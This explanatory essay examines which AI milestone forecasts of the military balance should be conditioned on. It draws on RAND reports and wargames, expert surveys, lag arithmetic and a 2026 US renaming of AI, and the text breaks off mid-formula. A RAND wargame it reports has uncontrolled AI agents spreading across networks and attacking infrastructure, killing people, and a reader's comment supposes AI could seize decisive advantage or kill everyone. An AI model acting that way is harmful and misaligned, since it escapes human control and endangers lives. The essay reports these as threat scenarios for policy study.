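# Which AI Milestone Should Forecasts of the Military Balance Be Conditioned On?

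## AI milestones and the military balance

The military balance is the relative ability of rival states to win, deter or coerce with force. To forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will change it, forecasters usually estimate when AI will reach a milestone, meaning some defined level of ability, and then add a lag, the time between the milestone and the military effect. The lag can be negative, since some effects may come before the milestone. A careful forecast is conditional. It gives one probability of a military change by a certain year if AI has reached the milestone and another if it has not. Forecasters disagree about which milestone to use. Some use superintelligence, some the automation of AI research, some human-level general AI, and some much narrower skills such as breaking into computer networks.

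### Nuclear, conventional and cyber forces

Several military balances exist, each decided by different things. The nuclear balance depends mostly on whether a state could still retaliate after an attack with its second-strike force, the weapons that would survive and remain usable. A state with a secure second-strike force can deter a rival that has more warheads, better aircraft and a larger army, so large changes elsewhere can leave the nuclear balance unchanged.

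Conventional forces can change a great deal in the meantime. In 1991 the United States and its allies defeated Iraq quickly, using precision-guided munitions, stealth aircraft and satellite reconnaissance. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland pointed out that Iraq's technology was a generation behind and that it had no allies to call on, which made the victory poor evidence about a war between equals. The war also did not affect the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which could still deter an American attack.

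Cyber forces depend on access to an opponent's software and networks. An attacker can copy a working intrusion tool at almost no cost, without building a factory or training a brigade, but the tool can become useless overnight if the defender repairs the flaw it exploits. The cyber balance can therefore shift faster than the other two and can also shift back.

The balances affect one another. Missile submarines deter because they are hard to find, and Gubrud expected that they would no longer be able to hide once states could make miniature sensors in vast numbers. A cyber attack on the systems that carry launch orders might also weaken deterrence. In either case a non-nuclear technology would change the nuclear balance, so forecasters have to name both the technology and the balance they are forecasting.

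A forecast of the military balance also has to say how large the change is. A balance shift is a change large enough to alter what a state could win or deter. If one state learns to get past air defences that would have stopped it a year earlier, the conventional balance has shifted, even though its opponent can still threaten nuclear retaliation. A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger change, a lead that lets one state impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, and keep that position. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. This monopoly shifted the balance enormously, but it was not a decisive strategic advantage because it did not last or let Washington dictate terms to Moscow.

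Gubrud's main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines ("assemblers") build products, and copies of themselves, out of molecular parts. He thought that a nation far enough ahead in it could disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties, but that no nation was likely to get that far ahead. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks until the new systems were very refined, politicians would probably lack the nerve to attack a large arsenal, and rivals would be hurrying to catch up. A nuclear power that had fallen behind could also postpone its vulnerability by building more warheads and hiding them better. Most of these reasons concern the gap between states. Every milestone in the table below therefore has a weakness, because the date on which the first AI system anywhere reaches some level does not determine how large that gap is.

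### The candidate milestones

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Narrow ability | AI does one militarily useful kind of work, such as autonomous cyber operations or strategic planning, to a stated standard |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human research team without AI |
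| Human-level general AI (AGI) | AI does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is vastly better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks |

The rows are ordered from narrow to broad. Another candidate, self-sufficient AI, means AI systems that, with the machines they run, could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. It does not fit on the same scale because it concerns machines and supplies as well as thinking.

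The Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones both depend on what a company would choose, which outsiders cannot easily observe. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that the leading AI laboratories are best placed to track how far AI has taken over their own research, and that outsiders working from indirect signals would do much worse. AI could plausibly pass either milestone some time before a rival government, or even the company's own, knew about it.

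Human-level general AI (AGI) has a different problem, which is that sources define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *AGI*, an explainer from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. Only OpenAI's definition includes physical work, so a forecaster who uses it may have to wait for advances in robotics before the milestone is met. Other definitions use financial or economic thresholds instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or economic growth of 10 percent.

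Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead, and that label is no steadier. Sarma and colleagues describe it in their summary as machines outperforming humans at every task. In a later chapter it is machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI could meet the second description many years before the first. (The RAND team let language models draft most of their text, and they list inconsistent terminology among the faults they had to correct. This one seems to have got through.)

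Definitions of superintelligence also vary. METR uses the word for AI that is more capable than every skilled human at intellectual tasks. That is a lower bar than "vastly better than the best" and fairly close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Two analysts who both write "superintelligence" may therefore be forecasting different milestones, listed in neighbouring rows of the table.

AI may not reach these levels in the order of the rows, partly because its abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues expect that AI may remain exceptional in some domains while struggling in others. They cite an October 2025 scoring scheme, based on a psychological model of human cognition, under which GPT-5 scored 57 percent of general intelligence, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. A system with such uneven abilities could surpass every human at finding software flaws without meeting any reasonable definition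 of AGI. The RAND team conclude that dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition. Several AI companies plan on the same assumption, tying their strictest safety measures to particular dangerous abilities rather than to general intelligence.

Automating AI research could further disrupt the order of the milestones. METR notes that systems short of AGI might automate much of the work of improving AI. The broader milestones could then follow in quick succession, and a military forecast would depend little on which of them the forecaster had picked. Without that automation, the broader milestones could be decades apart.

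A narrow ability does not always arrive early. Strategic planning for war is a single kind of work, but it draws on judgement about politics, deception and human fear, and planners have few great-power wars to learn from. AI might become capable of it only when general AI arrives, or later. Human-level AI might never have a clear arrival date. Gubrud expected AI to develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". By the time such systems could do every human job, they would be far better than people at most of them.

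### A definition of AGI from 1997

The term "artificial general intelligence" is now associated mostly with technology companies, but an early use of it comes from writing about war. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that a former colleague, Shane Legg, proposed the phrase to him for the title of a book published in 2005. A few years later, Goertzel learned that Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had already used it in his 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security.

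Gubrud meant AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, that can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and that is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. His examples included running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The AI did not have to be conscious or have any other human quality that the job did not require.

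Gubrud's definition makes military usefulness part of the milestone. An AI that does most office work better than people might well meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it would not meet Gubrud's if no armed force could yet use it because it fails under jamming or commanders have no way to check its advice. A forecaster who adopts Gubrud's definition must therefore expect a later milestone and a shorter lag between the milestone and its military effect, since some of the work of adapting AI to war has to be finished before the milestone is reached. The forecast date of the military effect need not change, but combining a milestone date based on one definition with a lag based on another introduces an error.

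Gubrud gave no single year, but he thought that molecular manufacturing and AGI might both arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. He cited extrapolations in which computers would match human brains, for the same cost, within a few decades. He forecast the military consequences in more detail. In his account, people limit weapons production and military operations because they tire, go home, make mistakes and balk at pointless wars. Once computers could replace them, a state could have a fully automated system of arms production and warfare that obeyed orders without delay or resistance. He expected the balance of power to shift abruptly, older weapons (including nuclear ones) to become vulnerable, and states to lose confidence in their ability to retaliate.

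Much of the danger, as he saw it, came from exponential growth. If a state's productive machinery can copy itself, its capacity doubles in each cycle of length *τ*. A rival that starts later by a time *d* is then behind by a factor of

2^(*d*/*τ*)

for as long as both keep doubling. Gubrud suggested that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate a delay of one hour is four doublings, or sixteen to one, and he thought that even an advantage of a few to one might be enough to assure the success of a first strike. Two roughly equal powers would each have strong reasons to start building early and, in a crisis, to attack early.

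The fifteen-minute figure applies only to such assemblers, which nobody has built. Gubrud argued that information technology alone might lead to much the same dilemmas, but he conceded that ordinary automated factories would copy themselves much more slowly. If they took a year, to pick a figure purely for illustration, a rival that began a month late would be about 6 percent behind, which would give either side little reason to start a war. Without the nanotechnology, the paper supports a more modest claim than its tone suggests, which is that AGI would start a change in the conventional balance at a speed that depended on factories, materials and energy. His arithmetic applies most directly today to the cyber balance, where copying is nearly free.

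### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with an agreed definition, forecasters can differ over what it means for a milestone to arrive. Sarma and colleagues, whose report RAND published in April 2026, separate three stages:

- **Capability existence:** the first time any AI system has the ability, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** the point at which people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, though before broad effects on society.
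- **Onset of societal transformation:** the point at which AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

Their example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when the first AGI system will exist, which might have only a few hundred users in one laboratory. The economist is predicting when employment figures will change, and that can't happen until firms have bought such systems, reorganised work around them and changed whom they hire. The fifteen-year gap reflects how long this takes, and the two may agree completely about AI itself.

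The time between the stages is uncertain. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and the RAND team add that very capable AI might help speed its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence of how fast armed forces will adopt AI, because anyone can try a free website without commitment, while an army that relies on a new system has to buy it, test it and retrain people to fight with it.

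The three stages fit the economy better than they fit the military balance. Sarma and colleagues place effects on national security in the last stage, next to labour markets, but they also advise governments to base security measures on the first, since dangerous capabilities can have consequences before they are widespread. Both positions make sense, but for different military balances. An intelligence agency could alter the cyber balance with a single system that finds unknown software flaws. Changing the conventional balance would normally require large amounts of equipment and units that know how to use it, so the date of deployment matters much more there.

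The definition of an AI milestone affects policy advice as well as forecast dates. The RAND team reports that participants in 2024 wargames made dramatically different policy recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

The United States government has added a confusion of its own by changing its official terminology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, explains that agencies must use the new term in reports, policy documents, websites and letters as far as the law permits. Statutes keep the old term, and nobody has to rewrite existing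 regulations or contracts. The president's science and technology assistant had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

Until Congress adopts a new one, the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. That definition covers both the most capable models and software that recommends films. Six days before the order, Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'*, written for the defence news site Defense One, that the new name was already a term of art.

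Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) that the Pentagon announced on 13 November that it had renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

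Government usage is still split between "AI" and "superintelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments, sometimes on the same page. The State Department calls its programme for AI supply chains a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then writes "AI" four times further down. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicts that Congress will reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it.

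The choice of definition affects how readers interpret official forecasts. Suppose a Pentagon paper in 2027 states that super intelligence will change the military balance with China by 2030. Under the order's definition, the statement is about AI in general, including software that armed forces already use, and many sceptics could accept it. Under the older technical meaning, it implies that machines vastly better than the best human minds will exist within three years and will have military effects by then. Lieu's usage falls between the two. A foreign intelligence analyst who assumed the older meaning could badly overestimate what Washington believes it has or will soon have.

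Official records will also be misleading because the order changed the terminology. A count of references to superintelligence in federal documents would jump in the autumn of 2026 even if no official had changed a single expectation, and one programme may now appear as AI in the law that funds it and as SI in the agency's plans. Spelling only partly helps to distinguish the two meanings. Giella notes that the industry typically writes the term as one word and Trump writes it as two, with capitals, but her article also describes the order as a switch to "superintelligence". If an executive-branch document from after September 2026 doesn't define the term, it is safest to assume that it means AI of any kind.

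## How the choice of milestone changes the forecast date

A forecast that starts from an AI milestone comes down to one sum:

date of the military effect = date of the milestone + lag

Choosing a later milestone shortens the lag between the milestone and the military shift but doesn't change the date of the shift, so each milestone needs its own lag. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028, AGI in 2031 and superintelligence in 2033, and expects the conventional balance between the United States and China to shift in 2036. The lags are then eight, five and three years. If the forecaster also expects the cyber balance to shift in 2029, the lags for that shift are one year, minus two years and minus four years.

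The eight-year lag also covers more than the three-year lag, because it includes the time automated researchers need to produce more general AI as well as the time armed forces need to adopt it. Historical estimates of how long armies took to adopt the radio or the aeroplane cover only adoption. A forecaster who adds such an estimate to the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher therefore leaves out several years of AI progress.

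Uncertainty causes a further problem, because the median milestone date plus the median lag need not equal the median date of the effect. Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2030 with probability 0.6 and in 2050 with probability 0.4. Suppose the lag is independent of the milestone date, and will be three years with probability 0.6 and fifteen years with probability 0.4. The medians are 2030 and three years, which add to 2033. But the effect comes in 2033 only if the milestone is early and the lag is short, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The next possible date is 2045, which requires an early milestone and a long lag. That has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and raises the cumulative probability to 0.60, so the median is 2045, twelve years later than the sum of the medians.

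In practice, the date of a milestone and the lag after it are probably not independent, because armed forces have twenty more years to prepare for a milestone that arrives twenty years later.

### Current milestone forecasts

Published milestone dates run from 2027 to 2116. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers from six leading AI venues. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

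Most of the 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour looks like an effect of wording. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour means that every occupation has become fully automatable. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone would come so much later than the first. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the question was only about what machines could do. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered one question and others answered the other, so the gap does not show that any researcher was inconsistent.

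Both medians come from combined curves rather than from any one researcher's answer. Each participant gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. A date as remote as 2116 probably depends a good deal on the shape of the curve.

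*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer expert figure, from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, also gave 80 percent, but their date was 2047.

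Some of those conditions make little sense for military purposes. An armed force might pay fifty times a human salary for a good AI operational planner, and a system that a government kept secret would not be commercially available. AI could therefore have large military effects for years without meeting this definition.

Definitions explain only part of the spread. A 2025 AI Digest survey asked 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, about high-level machine intelligence in almost the same words that AI Impacts had used with researchers. According to an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, half of the forecasters expected it by 2030, seventeen years before the researchers' median. The forecasters were a junior group, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that the technology would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

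According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A copy of the page saved by the reference site Longterm Wiki on 15 March 2026 shows September 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters. The question asks for a single software system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine while exchanging text, images and audio files with it. Another forecasting site, Manifold, mirrors the question with the same criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and an undated snapshot shows an expected date of 2036. Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus bar lower than many common definitions of AGI. They add that forecasting sites need checkable criteria, which narrows the target and probably makes the dates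 earlier.

The most recent forecasts give the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 percent, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ends its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post about whether anyone will be able to score that prediction, points out that the report doesn't define AGI for it. The missing definition matters because Benaich scores his old predictions. He counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

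| Milestone and definition | Forecast date | Source and time of forecast | Date plus five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher: AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2032 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No single date |
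| AGI, with no definition | 2027 | Benaich, in Lee, October 2026 | 2032 |
| Superintelligence: in Mowshowitz's usage, AI that can do approximately everything better than people | By 2030 | Patel, in Mowshowitz, November 2026 | 2035 |
| High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 | AI Digest survey, in Epoch AI, 2025 | 2035 |
| General AI: one system that meets the Metaculus criteria, including the two-hour test | September 2032 | Metaculus, in Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | 2037 |
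| High-level machine intelligence, as above | 2047 | Researcher survey, in Sarma and colleagues, October 2023 | 2052 |
| AGI: better than 90th-percentile professionals at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, given arrival before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 2055 |
| Full automation of labour: every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 | Researcher survey, in Sarma and colleagues, October 2023 | 2121 |

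The last column illustrates a common error by adding the same invented five-year lag to every AI date, which gives military dates from 2032 to 2121. In the bottom row, machines could do the job of every pilot, mechanic and general by 2116, yet the military balance would not shift until 2121. In the top row, five years would be enough to get from automated AI research to a changed balance, including any further AI progress that requires. Both assumptions would be hard to defend, but a forecaster who takes "about five years" from a study of military adoption and adds it to whichever AI date is available is making one of them.

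A forecaster who expects the military balance to shift in 2040 must assume a lag of thirteen years from a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, or about eight years from the Metaculus date. The other milestone dates fall after the shift. The researchers' 2047 is seven years after it, and the expert panel's 2050 is ten years after it. The full automation of labour comes 76 years after the shift, so it is useless as a warning.

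This calculation is limited because its rows come from different people. Someone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' date for automated research would not normally accept 2116 for the automation of labour, and should take both the milestone date and the lag from one consistent view of AI progress.

The later dates in the table are probably too late, though it is hard to say by how much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Within weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also appeared to have underestimated progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that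 take a person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Sarma and colleagues also mention that, according to limited data, forecasters have long placed AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The researchers' forecast of 2047 was 24 years away when they answered in 2023, and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026.

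None of this proves that the earliest dates are right. Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good short-term record is weak grounds for choosing a row, because people can agree about next year's test results and still be decades apart on the milestone.

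### Checking forecasts that use different milestones

With probabilities instead of single dates, a forecaster can test whether two forecasts built on different milestones are compatible. The test uses the law of total probability. For a balance shift by some year, it says

P(shift) = P(shift | milestone) × P(milestone) + P(shift | no milestone) × P(no milestone)

where the vertical bar means "given".

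Take an invented forecaster who gives human-level AI by 2030 a probability of 0.6. If it arrives, this forecaster puts the chance of a balance shift by 2035 at 0.5, and if it does not, at 0.1. The overall probability of a shift is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34

A colleague now asks the same forecaster to condition on superintelligence instead. The forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a probability of 0.3 and thinks it would bring a shift with probability 0.8, which contributes 0.24 to the overall probability of a shift. The overall probability is still 0.34, because the choice of milestone doesn't affect how likely a shift is. The remaining 0.10 must come from cases without superintelligence, which have a probability of 0.7, so the probability of a shift in those cases is 0.10 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.14.

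A forecaster who has been thinking hard about superintelligence may feel that not much will happen without it, and so say 0.02 instead. The total would then be 0.24 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.254, and the forecaster would have given two different probabilities for the same event by the same year.

Superintelligence by 2030 implies human-level AI by 2030, so the cases can go into one table:

| State of AI in 2030 | Probability | Chance of a shift by 2035 | Contribution |
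|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Human-level AI without superintelligence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| All cases | 1.0 | | 0.34 |

The 0.2 in the middle row follows from the earlier numbers. Human-level AI, with or without superintelligence, contributes 0.30 in total, and superintelligence accounts for 0.24 of that. The "neither" row alone rules out the answer of 0.02. Even if human-level AI short of superintelligence never shifted the balance, that row's 0.04 divided by the 0.7 probability of no superintelligence would make the chance of a shift without superintelligence almost 0.06. To keep 0.02, the forecaster would have to change other answers, including the 0.1.

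If 0.34 and 0.254 come from two people, they simply disagree, and a table like this helps them see where. They may agree about superintelligence but differ over how much damage ordinary AI could do to an air-defence network.

Analysts seldom publish forecasts in a form that allows this check. Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Unlike elections and crashes, the first superintelligence has no precedent, so any estimate of P(shift | superintelligence) will rest mostly on argument.

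### Conflicts that the dates conceal

A forecast in the form "AGI in 2035, military effects in 2040" leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive on time. In the invented example, this omission lowers the total probability of 0.34 by 0.04 when the milestone is human-level AI and by 0.10, nearly a third, when it is superintelligence. The omission matters more for demanding milestones because they are less likely to be reached by the deadline.

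The branch without the milestone is also easy to misread. "No human-level AI by 2030" includes human-level AI in January 2031, which would still have almost five years to affect the balance by 2035. A forecaster who imagines that AI has permanently stalled will underestimate the probability in that branch.

The expert panel's date of 2050 shows how a forecast can lose its condition when it is summarized. The date applies only if most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Given such agreement, the experts put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier, 50 percent on 2050 or earlier and 75 percent on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. They imply that AGI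 becomes more likely than not in about the late 2050s. Lee's opening summary gives the date as 2050 and, understandably for a single line, leaves out the 80 percent. A military planner who copied that date would be several years too early, even before adding any lag.

Military effects can also come before the milestone, because states may act on what they expect AGI to do. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest one, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. Later versions add destabilising "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see a danger before AGI arrives,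 in a race between states that expect whoever reaches it first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Games like RAND's can identify incentives under assumed payoffs, but not the probability that either government will act on them.

If China and the United States sabotaged each other's data centres in 2029, they might well delay AGI past 2030 and also change the military balance. That change would fall in the "no AGI" branch, where a forecaster who thinks of AGI as the cause of military change has probably given it a very low probability.

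One reader who replied to the AI Impacts announcement gave a different reason to doubt that the survey milestones have much to do with strategic dominance. The reader argued that AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or kill everyone, before anyone had observed high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labour. The reader offered no model to support this, but the survey definitions do require machines to be better than people at every task or in every occupation, including ones like hairdressing that a state does not need to automate to win a war.

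Sarma and colleagues distinguish between ability, deployment and transformation, and most of the AI forecasts in the table give dates only for ability. Mowshowitz adds another event that people may mean by "timelines", the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Unstated conditions cause trouble as well. Lifland and colleagues do state theirs, that no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place, but it sits in a parenthesis and is easy to lose in quotation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Superhuman AI Researcher has a 0.6 chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 0.1 chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 0.3, the overall probability is

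0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45

and "likely" has become "less likely than not". In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They are trying to make their own condition false, so nobody should read their date as a prediction of what will happen if people take their advice.

Other forecasts in the table are also conditional. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue without disruption, which rules out a major war over Taiwan's chip factories. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current trends in investment and progress will persist. These assumptions are reasonable for a forecast of technology, but they can exclude events that a forecast of the military balance needs to consider. A forecaster who uses such a date has to estimate the probability of disruption and include that scenario in the forecast.

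### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

The 2024 wargames, in which advice varied with the definition of AGI, were part of a series of crisis exercises at RAND, the American research organisation. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counts 52 runs in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry took part. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations on its web page.

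Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. Many groups play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants hear about a crisis, discuss what it means and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which it ran six times, the crisis was about AGI itself (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said was AGI.

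In both turns, the participants faced a problem of definition. They had to judge whether China's deadline was technically believable and whether the American company had built what it claimed. They also debated what the United States would lose if China crossed the threshold first, and whether an early lead would last.

Predd and colleagues report that each participant's definition of AGI influenced how long they thought the government had to respond, which in turn shaped their advice. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. In terms of the lag arithmetic, they were assuming a lag close to zero. Someone who thinks of AGI as software that does office work well, and that armies will take years to absorb, would see time for the normal procedures and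 less reason to risk a crisis with Beijing.

Participants' recommendations also depended on their views about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Participants who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

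RAND's exercises are modest evidence about how definitions affect policy advice, because its researchers looked for patterns in what participants said rather than giving one group a strict definition of AGI and another a loose one and comparing their advice. The cause could also run the other way, since a participant who already favours a hard line on China has reason to define AGI as something decisive. But it is plausible that experienced people in the same room, with the same intelligence reports, recommended different policies partly because they had different ideas of what AGI is.

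A different scenario, Robot Insurgency, did not focus on AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, covers four runs of it with 50 participants. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

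Here the advice depended on who was responsible. Participants said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they said, the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. They considered the two responses incompatible. They also listed measures worth taking in either case, including stronger cyber defences for military command systems and critical infrastructure. A government can prepare those measures without deciding whether the agents would count as AGI.

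Participants at a January 2026 meeting on AGI and global risk, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, reached a similar view. They broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious national security risks, even though "AGI" remains a contested term (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They expected the risks to grow as AI became more capable, without depending on any single milestone. That is a sensible basis for preparing, but a forecaster who has to give a date still needs to choose a starting point and a lag that fits it.

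## The case for superintelligence

Forecasters who start from superintelligence usually have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, the largest possible change in the military balance. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such an advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit the threat of a second strike with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. That threat also protects much weaker states, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article (republished by Fakti as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*). The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either government to do what it wants.

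The case for superintelligence as the milestone is that nothing less could defeat rivals' second-strike forces, which the leading state would have to do to overcome their nuclear arsenals. If a lead of 1,000 to one in wealth cannot overcome even a small arsenal, AI that merely makes a country richer or its army better probably can't either.

### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. If a government set them to work on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would also take over physical labour, so the leading state could outproduce all others. He predicts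 that within years, armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years and stresses that it was not godlike. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

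His numbers allow a rough check. If weapons research runs *k* times as fast as normal and the leader is *L* years ahead, the gap in weapons technology is at most about

*k* × *L*

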